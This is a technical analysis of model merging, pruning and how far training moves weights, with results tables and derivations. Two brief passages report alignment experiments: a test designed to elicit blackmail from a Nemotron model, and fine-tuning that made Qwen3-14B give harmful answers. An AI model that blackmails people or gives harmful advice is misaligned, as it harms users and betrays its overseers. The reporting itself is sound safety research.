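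### How WIDEN chooses its weights

WIDEN, short for "weight disentanglement", replaces the single λ with a separate number for each column of each weight matrix in each model. For a matrix with k columns, it works as follows:

1. Split every column into a magnitude (its length) and a direction (the column divided by its length).
2. Compare both parts with the starting checkpoint. The change in magnitude is the absolute difference between the two lengths, and the change in direction is 1 minus the cosine between the old and new directions.
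3. Within each model, rank the columns by how much they changed, once for magnitude and once for direction. The least changed column scores 1/k and the most changed scores 1.
4. For each column, turn the models' scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function. With two models whose scores are r and r′, the first gets eʳ / (eʳ + eʳ′).
5. Calibrate: if a column's score is more than t times the average score, raise its weight to 1.
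6. Average the column's magnitude weight and direction weight, multiply that column of the model's update by the result, and add the updates to the starting checkpoint.

Suppose a column has a score of 0.9 in Sailor and 0.3 in the chat model. The softmax gives weights of 0.65 and 0.35. With t = 1, Sailor's score is above the average of about 0.5, so its weight rises to 1, while the chat model's stays at 0.35.

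Because of the ranking, these weights do not depend on the size of the updates. Sailor's columns changed far more than the chat model's, but both sets of columns get the same scores, spread evenly from 1/k to 1. WIDEN therefore gives both updates the same weights on average, and Sailor's part of the merged model remains more than ten times as large as the chat model's.

Yu and colleagues tried calibration settings of t = 1 and t = 2. The average score is just over one half, so at t = 2 the threshold is just over 1, which no column can reach. At t = 1, half of all columns pass and the average weight is roughly 0.7. WIDEN then resembles task arithmetic with λ ≈ 0.7 and extra emphasis on the columns that changed most.

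But Yu and colleagues tested task arithmetic only at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, so some of WIDEN's advantage could come from a better overall strength rather than a better choice of columns. Their ablation also suggests this. Calibration, which raises the average weight from 0.5, improved the 7B merge's South-East Asian results by 72.87%, while splitting columns into magnitude and direction improved them by 20.08%. Task arithmetic with a separately tuned scale for each update would have been a fairer baseline.

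### Dropping entries from Sailor's update

Yu and colleagues left DARE out of the merging results because it had already failed on Sailor alone. They dropped part of Sailor-7B's update, either at random, as DARE does, or by removing the smallest entries, and tested each version on three Vietnamese tasks.

The table orders their results by the estimated error in the update, as a percentage of the update's length. For DARE, the error is √(p / (1 − p)), from the variance formula in the previous section. For dropping the smallest entries, the error is the length of the dropped part. Sailor-7B's deciles closely fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.0044. In a bell curve, the smallest 30% of entries account for only 1.5% of the squared length, so dropping them gives an estimated error of 12%.

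| Entries dropped | Estimated error | XQuAD | XCOPA | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.81 | 72.20 | 45.33 |
| Smallest 10% | 2% | 54.23 | 72.80 | 45.44 |
| Smallest 30% | 12% | 52.44 | 72.20 | 44.78 |
| Smallest 50% | 27% | 49.19 | 70.00 | 43.67 |
| Random 10% | 33% | 47.56 | 64.20 | 41.00 |
| Smallest 80% | 59% | 13.77 | 59.00 | 34.56 |
| Random 30% | 65% | 5.90 | 55.60 | 30.56 |

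Dropping 30% at random badly damaged the model. Its scores were only about five points above chance on XCOPA, where guessing gets 50%, and on Belebele, where guessing gets 25%. Dropping the smallest 30% lowered the score on any task by at most 1.4 points. From the second row down, all three scores fall as the estimated error rises, whichever method caused the error.

This is the opposite of the usual result for fine-tuned models such as MetaMath-7B. When Deng and colleagues dropped 95% of that model's update, DARE harmed the model less than keeping the largest entries did, even though DARE's error was more than four times the length of the update.

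DARE introduces random noise, whereas dropping the smallest entries always removes part of what training added. When the update is small, like MetaMath-7B's, noise several times as long as the update may be harmless, so losing a consistent part of the update matters more. The noise causes the damage in an update as large as Sailor's. MetaMath-llema-7B, the other model with a large update, also did much better when it kept the update's largest entries.

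### Continued pre-training that did combine with chat tuning

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, took the chat update from one version of a model and added it to another version's base:

W_new chat = W_new base + (W_old chat − W_old base)

If the new base comes from continued pre-training of the old one, this is task arithmetic with λ = 1. Cao and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 3.1 on a made-up biography of a "Dr. Fantasy" and then added Llama 3.1's own chat update. The resulting 8B and 70B models both correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the biography, while the ordinary chat models answered none correctly. The merged models mostly kept their general abilities. The 8B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 69.4 to 69.3, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 71.5 to 73.9. But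 its score on HumanEval fell from 69.5 to 60.4, and on a test of calling software tools from 67.9 to 56.5.

This run trained the 8B model for only 125 steps on sequences of 512 tokens, or about half a million tokens if each of the eight GPUs processed one sequence per step. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵, so an Adam-type optimizer could have moved a typical weight by at most about 0.00125, less than a quarter of Sailor-7B's 90% point. The experiment shows that a chat update can survive some continued pre-training, but it doesn't test an update as large as Sailor's.

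Cao and colleagues also added Llama 3's chat update to the base version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained independently of their experiment. For the 8B model, this raised the IFEval score from 32.3 to 72.3, slightly above the official Llama 3.1 chat model's 71.5. On the mathematics test MATH, the merged model scored 28.9, compared with 49.7 for the official one. Scaling the chat update by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 changed the results little. They do not report the distance between the two base models, so this success can't be related to distance either.

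In *OPTIMER*, Song and Utiyama (2026) used a larger budget. They continued pre-training Gemma 3 27B separately on Japanese, Chinese, English, mathematics and code, for a billion tokens and 2,000 steps each. They then added these updates and Gemma's chat update to the base model, each with its own scale. An automatic search tried 100 combinations of scales and scored each on a small sample of test questions.

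Merging the Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and chat updates with searched scales, after applying DARE to the updates, gave an average test score of 70.37. The same procedure with equal scales gave 65.48, about five points lower. Equal-scale task arithmetic without DARE gave 58.29, and TIES gave 50.41. Training one model on the Japanese, Chinese and mathematics datasets together and then adding the chat update gave 63.71, so separate training followed by a merge with searched scales did better than joint training.

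Plain task arithmetic scored 0.40 on the programming test MBPP, compared with 62.00 when DARE was applied first. The size of the weight change can't easily explain this gap, because DARE leaves the expected update unchanged. Song and Utiyama found that the failing models in their experiments wrote code with faults such as missing indentation.

The search succeeded partly by using little of the continued pre-training. It gave the chat update a large scale and most of the others small ones. In a search for the best mathematics score, for example, the scales were 0.93 for chat, 0.21 for mathematics and about 0.1 or less for everything else. The merged models' updates had a cosine above 0.97 with the chat update. Since the chat update was nearly perpendicular to the others, the rest of each merged update was at most about a quarter as long as the chat part. In a full-strength merge with Sailor,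 the continued pre-training part would be more than ten times as long as the chat part.

The absolute scores need some caution because the official chat model solves only 15.39% of GSM8K and averages 39.44 under Song and Utiyama's prompts. Comparisons between merged models are therefore more informative than comparisons with the chat model. Song and Utiyama warn that longer continued pre-training would need measures to keep the models from drifting too far from the base. In their Japanese run, performance peaked early, while the update was still short.

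Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues (2024) describe an older merge, made after a much longer training run, in *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging*. They trained Llama 3 70B on 20 billion tokens, mostly financial filings, and its scores fell on all four groups of general tests. Merging it with the original chat model using TIES recovered much of the loss, and the merged model still predicted financial text better than the original. They kept 75% of the entries and set the scales by hand, between 0 and 0.5 depending on the layer. But they had started from the chat model instead of the base, so the model they trained already included the chat update, and the merge only had to repair a chat model rather than create one.

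More recent work transfers mid-training in the same way, a method called grafting. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of the base version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B on 190 million tokens, including documents about a fictional "Charter" for assigning crews to trading ships. They added the resulting weight change to Google's instruction-tuned version, then fine-tuned the model on examples in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a control model with a graft from 50 million tokens of unrelated text. (These figures come from the paper's full table; its text gives the uplift as 34%.) With reasoning switched on, a grafted model sometimes quoted phrases that had appeared only in mid-training, so at least some of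 the knowledge transferred.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a mid-training update to a model after fine-tuning worked better than mid-training the model before fine-tuning. The experiment used a 120-billion-weight Nemotron model that other researchers had mid-trained on about a billion tokens, including documents about good conduct. In a test designed to elicit blackmail, the model that was mid-trained and then fine-tuned committed blackmail 31.5% of the time, against 37% for a control. Adding the mid-training update after fine-tuning lowered the rate to 1.2%. This update was the difference between two mid-trained models, one trained with the conduct documents and one without. The subtraction removes any weight changes the two runs shared, so the update may be smaller than one from a full mid-training run.

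### Size, mismatched scales and direction

The size of Sailor's update best explains the pruning failures. The pruning experiments involve only that update, so the failures can't come from a conflict with a second update or from the choice of a shared scale. The loss also follows the estimated error closely across two very different ways of dropping entries.

A mismatch in update size does not ruin a merge by itself. The updates of WizardLM-13B and the code-alpaca model differ in size about 50-fold, far more than those of Sailor and Qwen1.5-Chat. When Yu and colleagues merged the first pair by task arithmetic, the result scored 31.70% on HumanEval, between WizardLM's 36.59% and code-alpaca's 23.78%. But a larger update can mask the effect of a smaller one. WizardMath-13B's update is about 20 times as large as code-alpaca's, and merging the two models preserved WizardMath's mathematical ability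 (64.67% on GSM8K, against 64.22% before) but solved only 8.54% of HumanEval. WizardMath's own training may also have damaged its coding. Yu and colleagues give no code scores for WizardMath alone, so their results can't rule this out.

The 14B merge of Qwen1.5-Chat and Sailor by task arithmetic wrote much worse answers than either parent. Sailor's update doesn't seem to have simply overwhelmed the chat update, since the merged model should then have answered about as well as Sailor. The size of Sailor's update could still explain the result, because the chat update was learned on Qwen1.5's weights, and Sailor's training had moved those weights a long way. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that the assumption that updates simply add up is less reliable when distances are large. But only two values of λ were tested,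 so a badly chosen scale remains a real possibility. Song and Utiyama's gain from changing only the scales makes it more plausible.

TIES seems to have failed for some other reason. Trimming can't be the main cause, because the TIES merges kept at least half of each update, and dropping the smallest half of Sailor-7B's update lowered its XQuAD score by less than five points. The uneven halving of Sailor's entries would produce an error of about a third of the update's length, similar to dropping 10% at random, which also left Sailor working. Yet the 7B TIES merge scored 7.70 on the same Vietnamese test. A TIES merge of WizardLM and code-alpaca also scored zero on both programming tests, so the method's failures are not specific to continued pre-training.

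Little evidence suggests that chat tuning and continued pre-training change the weights in opposite directions. Song and Utiyama measured a cosine of about 0.03 between the chat update and their continued pre-training updates, and 0.29 to 0.31 between pairs of continued pre-training updates. Perpendicular updates do not cancel, but they can still interfere because they may change the same outputs through different weights. Yu and colleagues did not publish the cosine between Sailor's update and the chat update.

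Even a single update of normal size can fail when it is added to a different checkpoint from the one it was trained on. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on risky financial advice, which also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used LoRA, a method that builds the update from two small matrices. When they trained the chat model directly, it gave harmful answers 17.0% of the time. When they instead trained the base model on the same conversations and added that update to the chat model, it gave none, although one of the two LoRA matrices was slightly longer than in the direct version (1.66 against 1.57). Training for three epochs instead of one lengthened that matrix to 2.39 but still produced no harmful answers. Harmful answers appeared only when the researchers scaled up the one-epoch update, reaching 12.2% at 2.5 times its normal strength. They attribute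 the failure to the mismatch between the weights the update was trained on and the weights it was added to.

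## Why the distance grows: learning rate, steps and rounding

Developers usually run continued pre-training for more optimizer steps than supervised fine-tuning, and at a higher learning rate. Under Adam, those two choices explain much of the difference in how far the weights move. The training data also matters, mainly because it affects how long successive steps push a weight in the same direction. If the training software keeps the weights in a low-precision number format, rounding can stop most of them from moving at all.

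### From one step to a whole run

Adam moves a weight by the learning rate times the ratio m/√v, where m averages recent gradients and v averages their squares. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) prove that this ratio can't exceed 10 with Adam's default settings. Every past gradient has at least a hundredth as much weight in v as in m, so v is at least m²/100. With the settings that the developers of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 used, the limit is 1.41. A steady gradient gives a ratio of 1, and Miahi and Belilovsky expect ordinary training to stay near or below that.

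So a weight that every step pushes the same way travels about the sum of the learning rates:

longest distance ≈ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, and T is the number of steps. With a constant learning rate η, the sum is ηT.

Now suppose that the gradient's sign is random from batch to batch. Each gradient enters m gradually, with a tenth of it counting at the first step, 9% at the next, 8.1% at the one after, and so on. These shares add up to one, so each gradient eventually moves the weight by about one learning rate in a random direction. The variances of independent moves add, which makes the typical distance

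random distance ≈ √(η₁² + η₂² + … + η_T²)

or η√T at a constant learning rate. A single step is shorter, about 0.23η, because m averages out much of the noise. (That is close to the measured 0.2 from the first section.) The steps still add up to η√T because neighbouring steps share most of their gradients and so tend to agree.

The two formulas give very different results for long runs. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight could have moved by 0.1 if every step went in the same direction, but by only about 0.001 if the directions were random. Even a slight bias toward one direction matters, because a ratio that averages 0.05 instead of zero adds a steady movement of 0.005, five times as much as the random part.

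### Weight decay and the pull of the minimum

AdamW's weight decay is one of two things that limit the distance. At each step it shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, often 0.1. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, this removes 0.003% of the weight per step, so the effect of an old move fades over about 33,000 steps. Each random step adds η² to the variance, and decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of it. The two balance when the typical distance reaches √(η / (2λ)), which is about 0.04 at this learning rate. At a fine-tuning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the same fading would take two million steps, so weight decay hardly affects a normal fine-tuning run.

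The other force is the gradient of the loss, which changes sign once a weight has passed the value that gives the lowest loss and pushes the weight back. This happens quickly where the loss rises steeply on both sides and slowly where it is nearly flat.

### The numbers for WizardCoder and Code Llama

The published entries of WizardCoder's update are enough to estimate the length of its fine-tuning. Each entry is the change in one weight from Code Llama, and the middle 80% of these changes lie within 0.00018 of zero. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.00014. The largest change is 0.0019, about twice the maximum expected if all 13 billion weights had moved in random walks, so at least a few weights must have moved consistently in one direction.

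If the typical weight moved in a random direction at each step and the most-changed weight always moved in the same direction, their changes would be about η√T and ηT, where η is the average learning rate and T is the number of steps. Setting these to the measured 0.00014 and 0.0019 gives about 180 steps at an average learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The developers' published recipe for a version of WizardCoder built on a different base model used 200 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and averaged about half that.

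*StarCoder* (2023), which describes a 15.5-billion-weight code model, is a good guide to Code Llama's settings. The model's developers pre-trained it in batches of 4 million tokens, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The 13B Code Llama had the same batch size and peak rate, so its first 500 billion tokens of code training would have taken about 125,000 steps. The learning rates over those steps would add up to about 20, and the random distance would be about 0.07.

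WizardCoder's total update from Llama 2, including the later stages, has entries with a standard deviation of about 0.03. This is less than half the random estimate and under 0.2% of the longest possible distance. Weight decay could explain why it is below the random estimate, since it would make random movement level off at about 0.029 at the average learning rate of 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. The match is partly luck, because the learning rate was not constant and the later stages added some movement of their own.

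Code Llama's training had roughly 16 times the average learning rate of WizardCoder's fine-tuning and 700 times as many steps. If all the movement were random, the extra steps would multiply the distance by about 26, the square root of 700. Combined with the higher learning rate, that would move Code Llama's weights about 400 times as far as WizardCoder's, but the measured ratio is 210.

The same arithmetic gives a much shorter distance for some continued pre-training. After pre-training, StarCoder's developers trained the model for 8,500 more steps on Python code, or about 34 billion tokens, at a learning rate that fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The random estimate for this stage is 0.003, a tenth of Code Llama's distance and only about twice that of the fine-tuned WizardLM-13B. (StarCoder's developers did in fact call it fine-tuning, although they used the same Python text as in pre-training.)

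### A test with the learning rate and steps under control

These estimates come from models that differ in many ways. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) provides a cleaner test, with runs that all start from the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The fine-tuning runs used the same dataset of chat responses, eight examples per step and a constant learning rate. The optimizer kept the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format precise enough to record very small changes.

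To turn the two formulas into relative displacements, we need the typical size of a weight. We estimate a root mean square of about 0.02 from Miahi and Belilovsky's statistics for this model (a median absolute weight of 0.0114 and a 95th percentile of 0.0374).

| Learning rate | Steps | Measured displacement | If steps are random | If all steps agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 600 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 | 0.015 |
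| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600 | 0.0060 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 600 | 0.037 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 2.5 |

The random estimate is within a factor of about two of every measured displacement, although the displacements cover a 28-fold range. The longest possible distance overestimates them by a factor of 11 to 150.

Raising the learning rate 100 times increased the displacement only 28 times, because the run with the lowest rate moved further than random steps would take it and the run with the highest rate moved less far. Random steps would make displacement grow as the 0.5th power of the number of steps. Between step 50 and step 600, it grew roughly as the 0.68th power at the lowest rate, the 0.59th at the middle rate and the 0.45th at the highest. At the lowest rate, the model had probably not moved far enough for its gradients to change much, so successive steps still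 pointed partly in the same direction. At the highest rate, many weights had probably reached the point where the gradient of the loss pushed them back.

Growth slows further with longer training. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, training for 10,000 steps instead of 600, nearly 17 times as many, increased the displacement only 2.8 times, from 0.0060 to 0.017. Displacement therefore grew as about the 0.37 power of the number of steps.

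Shiromani's preference-training (DPO) runs come even closer to a random walk. The displacement after 600 steps was 0.00032, 0.0029 and 0.030 at the three learning rates, which is almost proportional to the rate. Shiromani also repeated the runs at the two higher learning rates, this time with the rate declining linearly. If the steps were random, this should reduce the displacement to 58% of its previous value, and the measured values were 59% and 57%.

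### Slow growth in pre-training

Shiromani also measured the distance between checkpoints from pre-training. For Olmo 3 7B, each window in the table ends at the last checkpoint of the main pre-training stage, before mid-training.

| Steps in the window | Relative displacement |
|---|---|
| 814 | 0.027 |
| 7,814 | 0.065 |
| 30,814 | 0.102 |
| 100,814 | 0.156 |
| 400,814 | 0.356 |
| 1,000,814 | 0.918 |

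For windows of up to 10,000 steps, the displacement grows as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.35 and 0.42, much as in the long fine-tuning run. For windows longer than 400,000 steps, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, because those windows include the earlier part of the run, when learning rates were high.

In Pythia-1.4B, an older open model, the distance grows as the number of steps to a power of about 0.36 for windows that start at step 100,000 and 0.49 for windows that end at the final step. The learning rate was falling over this period, which would explain the difference. Lengthening a window with a fixed start adds later steps with a lower learning rate, while lengthening one with a fixed end adds earlier steps with a higher learning rate.

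To explain the slow growth, Shiromani uses a noisy quadratic model of training. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. Moving a distance x from the bottom in some direction raises the loss by ½cx², where c is the curvature, or steepness, in that direction. One step of plain gradient descent then gives

new x = x − ηcx + η × noise

The model assumes that steeper directions have noisier gradients, with a noise variance of c/B for a batch of size B. At each step, the noise adds η²c/B to the variance of x, and the pull towards the bottom removes a fraction 2ηc of it. The balance is a variance of η/(2B), which does not depend on the curvature. The curvature determines only how soon x gets there, which takes about 1/(ηc) steps. Between two checkpoints w steps apart, the expected squared movement in that direction is

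(η/B) × (1 − e^(−ηcw))

Over a window of w steps, the squared distance moved in a nearly flat direction grows in proportion to w, so the distance grows as √w. In a steep direction, the squared distance has already levelled off at η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. As the window gets longer, more directions level off, so the total distance grows more slowly than √w.

Shiromani calculated the total for 2 million directions with steadily decreasing curvature and got powers of 0.42 to 0.44, just above Olmo's 0.35 to 0.42. With 20 million directions, the powers rise to between 0.45 and 0.47. How closely the model matches Olmo therefore depends partly on the number of directions, which Shiromani did not measure, and the model explains only part of the slowdown. It also assumes that the curvature and the learning rate stay fixed, which is not true over tens of thousands of steps.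 In a version adapted to Adam, every weight starts on the same random walk, with a squared distance of η²w, and the weights in steep directions level off first.

### Why the stage's name is a poor guide

In Olmo 3, as is usual, fine-tuning moved the weights less than continued pre-training did. Mid-training and long-context extension together moved them by 0.371 of their length, while fine-tuning moved the thinking model's weights by 0.150. The fine-tuned chat model was 0.162 from the base.

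The learning rate can explain most of this gap. The two continued pre-training stages took about 60,000 steps, at rates that peaked at 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and fell to zero. The thinking model's fine-tuning took about 45,000 steps, assuming its batches held a million tokens, as *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists for a later model's nearly identical fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore took a similar number of steps, but its peak learning rate was only a quarter as high, and the displacement was 2.5 times smaller.

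When pre-training used a low learning rate, it moved the weights no further than fine-tuning did. The last 100,000 steps of Olmo 3's main pre-training covered about 420 billion tokens at a learning rate near 3 × 10⁻⁵. They moved the weights by 0.156, almost exactly as far as 45 billion tokens of fine-tuning moved the thinking model. Shiromani also measured a window running from the last 142,000 steps of main pre-training through mid-training and long-context extension. The weights moved by 0.383 over that window and by 0.371 over the later stages alone, so almost 600 billion extra tokens added only 0.012.

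Fine-tuning runs vary so much in learning rate and length that the term "fine-tuning" doesn't indicate how far the weights move. *OLMo* (2024) gives a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for instruction tuning the first OLMo model, which is a twenty-fifth of the rate for Olmo 3's thinking model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint, with about 47 billion tokens for the chat model and 167 billion for the thinking model. The second run used more tokens than Olmo 3's mid-training and long-context extension combined.

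A large token count doesn't necessarily mean many steps, either. Mellum2's developers used about 8.4 million tokens per step, so the 167 billion tokens took about 20,000 steps, fewer than half as many as Olmo 3 took for 45 billion tokens. The two learning rates aren't comparable, because Mellum2's developers used Muon instead of Adam.

### Does new knowledge need larger changes?

Continued pre-training may also move the weights further because it teaches the model more. A model learning Thai has to acquire new vocabulary and facts, while one learning to chat can mostly reuse what it knows. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, similarly attributes the small updates of reinforcement learning to training on text close to what the model already writes, which requires only small shifts.

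The content of training has some effect on distance. With the same starting weights, learning rate and number of steps, Shiromani's supervised fine-tuning moved the weights 4.1 times as far as preference training at the lowest rate, 2.1 times as far at the middle rate and 1.2 times as far at the highest. This effect is plausible under Adam even though the size of the gradients cancels out, because unfamiliar text could produce gradients that point in similar directions for longer, which would push the distance above the random estimate.

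But training on more examples doesn't always move the weights farther. Another of Shiromani's fine-tuning runs processed eight times as many examples as the 600-step run, at the same learning rate, yet moved the weights less. It took 300 steps with 128 examples each and moved them by 0.0048, while the 600-step run used eight examples per step and moved them by 0.0060.

It is hard to tell from released models whether new knowledge or the training settings caused a large weight change, because developers choose high learning rates and long runs when they want a model to learn a lot. A matched experiment would start three runs from one checkpoint, with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule, number of steps, tokens per step and number format. One run would train on a language new to the model, another on text like its pre-training data, and the third on chat examples that require no new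 knowledge. If the first run moved the weights several times as far as the others, that would strongly support new knowledge as the explanation. If all three moved the weights about equally far, the training settings would be the better explanation.

Even a clear difference would not show that new knowledge *needs* a large update, since a smaller one might have taught the same thing. Testing that would require a penalty on distance, like the one Deng and colleagues applied to BERT with hardly any change in its score. If the same penalty stopped a model from learning a new language but not a chat format, the new language would need the larger change.

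### How bf16 rounding freezes weights

So far, the calculations have assumed that the computer can record every step. Many training runs use bf16, a 16-bit format that takes half the memory of fp32 but can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Here is what happens to a weight of about 0.01 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶:

1. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart.
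2. Adam calculates a step of about 0.000005.
3. The new value is much closer to the old bf16 value than to the next one, so it rounds back to the old value.
4. The next step starts from the old value again, and the weight never moves.

A step changes a weight only if it is larger than half the gap between neighbouring representable values. For a weight w, half the gap is between |w|/512 and |w|/256. Weights with magnitudes above about 256 to 512 times the learning rate therefore don't change, however long training lasts. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, this threshold is between 0.0013 and 0.0026, well below the median weight magnitude of 0.0114 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

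The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32. The optimizer adds its steps to this copy, and the software rounds to bf16 only for the network's calculations. Small steps then accumulate, and the bf16 value of the weight in the example changes after six or seven steps in the same direction. But developers commonly load the model in bf16 and turn on the trainer's mixed-precision option, which does not create an fp32 copy. Shiromani ran the Qwen2.5-0.5B experiments with and without the fp32 copy, for 600 steps each.

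| Training | Learning rate | Weights frozen without fp32 copy | Displacement with fp32 copy | Displacement without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 0.0013 | 0.00019 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 0.0060 | 0.0039 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Preference training | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 0.00032 | 0.000023 |
| Preference training | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91% | 0.0029 | 0.00059 |
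| Preference training | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 37% | 0.030 | 0.017 |

At the highest learning rate, up to 46% of the weights froze in repeated runs with the data in a different order. At the two lower rates, models with an fp32 copy of their weights moved between 1.5 and 14 times as far as those without one.

The distance falls less than one might expect from the share of frozen weights, probably because rounding also lengthens some steps. A step just over half a gap is rounded up to a full gap, so some of the small weights that can move take steps up to twice as long as those Adam computed.

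Training without an fp32 copy of the weights can also distort comparisons between runs. With the copy, a 100-fold increase in learning rate increased the fine-tuning displacement 28-fold. Without it, the displacement grew about 110-fold, because the higher rate also unfroze most of the weights, whose updates had been lost to rounding at the lower rate.

### Why reinforcement learning seems to change few weights

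Rounding also affects counts of changed weights. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a 2025 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% to 86% of weights were unchanged in six of its seven reinforcement-learning models, and about 47% in the seventh. In the six models it classes as supervised fine-tuning, 2% to 60% were unchanged, so the two ranges overlap.

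Miahi and Belilovsky investigated the source of this apparent sparsity by training five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with reinforcement learning. The runs lasted 400 steps, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and fp32 master copies. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bf16 values did not change. The optimizer was adjusting nearly every weight, but usually by too little to change its bf16 value. Learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made the runs unstable, which gives developers a reason to use lower rates, at which rounding hides most changes.

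Over a run, small changes accumulate in the fp32 copy, but many are still small enough to be lost to rounding when a developer saves the final model in bf16. Shiromani repeated the published preference training of OLMo 2 1B twice, keeping an fp32 copy of the weights. Rounding the results to bf16 left 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights identical to their starting values, compared with 47.9% in the released model. The lengths of the released and repeated updates differed by less than 1%, so relative displacement is much less sensitive to storage precision than a count of changed weights.

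Reinforcement learning changes nearly all of a model's weights when the change is measured precisely enough. In three of Shiromani's runs on grade-school mathematics, nearly all fp32 weights had changed after 150 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in fp32 removes the sparsity of the weight updates.

Balashov reports that two runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 20% expected by chance. He takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning relies on a particular subnetwork. Rounding would produce some overlap even without such a subnetwork, because small weights need smaller steps to change their bf16 values, and two runs from the same checkpoint start with the same small weights.

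The share of unchanged weights also depends on how far training went. Wu and colleagues found that it fell as reinforcement learning continued. Shiromani's measurements show the same relationship across the five Olmo 3 models that Ettinger and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. The model with the smallest update (a relative displacement of 0.00064) had 72% of its weights unchanged, and the share fell with each larger update, to 53% at 0.0015. After Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, which had a displacement of 0.15 or more, 1% of weights were unchanged.

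A threshold can make such counts more reliable. Neighbouring bf16 values differ by 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight's size, so Runwal and colleagues' 1% threshold excludes a change from one value to the next. Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.00001, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring values for any weight above about 0.002. For most weights, their count therefore still depends on whether the stored bf16 value changed at all.

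## Equal distances, different abilities: mid-training Granite and Nemotron-H

If the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far weights move, two training runs with the same settings should move them about equally far, even on different data. PRISM, by Runwal and colleagues, compares two such runs, which mid-trained the same base model with and without science data. The weights moved almost exactly the same distance in both runs, but after reinforcement learning one model scored 17 points higher than the other on a science test.

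### The models, the data and the scores

PRISM reports weight measurements for two of its seven base models, both with 8 billion weights. IBM's Granite-3.3 combines attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H replaces most of the attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running summary.

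Mid-training took 25,000 steps of about a million tokens each, with a learning rate that peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell to a tenth of that. Both data mixtures contained web pages, chat, mathematics and code. One also included worked answers to science questions, from two datasets totaling about 1.15 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning then took 1,000 steps, with a learning rate that fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to zero.

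These are the results for Granite. The code score averages two tests, the math score averages three, and the science score comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The last column averages the three scores. Runwal and colleagues took the best checkpoint from each reinforcement-learning run, which slightly favors that stage.

| Mid-training data | Reinforcement-learning data | Code | Math | Science | Average |
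|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.07 | 8.95 | 22.56 | 11.19 |
| Math, code | None | 10.71 | 44.99 | 19.02 | 24.91 |
| Math, code, science | None | 10.58 | 48.75 | 29.12 | 29.48 |
| Math, code | Math, code | 19.78 | 53.19 | 35.52 | 36.16 |
| Math, code, science | Math, code | 20.38 | 52.04 | 52.86 | 41.76 |

### Two mixtures, one distance

Runwal and colleagues computed the relative displacement of each weight matrix and combined the results by layer type. The table shows how far mid-training moved each model from its base.

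| Model | Mixture | Attention | MLP | Mamba | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | Math, code | 0.177 | 0.333 | – | 0.177 |
| Granite-3.3 | Math, code, science | 0.175 | 0.329 | – | 0.175 |
| Nemotron-H | Math, code | 0.232 | 0.292 | 0.140 | 0.113 |
| Nemotron-H | Math, code, science | 0.230 | 0.289 | 0.138 | 0.112 |

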